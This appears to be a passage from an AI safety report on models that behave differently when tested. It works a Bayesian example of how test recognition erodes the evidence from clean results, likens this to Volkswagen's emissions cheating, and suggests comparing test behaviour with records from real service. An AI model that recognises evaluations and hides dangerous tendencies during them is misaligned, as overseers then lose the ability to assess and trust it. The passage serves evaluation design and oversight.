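A model that behaves differently under test threatens even a well-defined case, because every statistical argument from testing assumes that the component will behave the same way in service. METR (2026) raised this concern in March, warning that it might have weakened the alignment assessment in an earlier Anthropic report. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that testing would expose it 80 percent of the time. With no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to

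$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If a model with the tendency would recognise the tests half the time and then behave well, a clean result leaves about a 6 percent chance that the tested model has the tendency. If such a model would always recognise the tests, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many tests the model passes.

Established industries have faced a version of this problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Developers can similarly replay real tasks as tests and compare the model's behaviour with records of how it behaved in service. This can reveal frequent misbehaviour, but not harmful behaviour that occurs only in rare situations missing from both the tests and the records.
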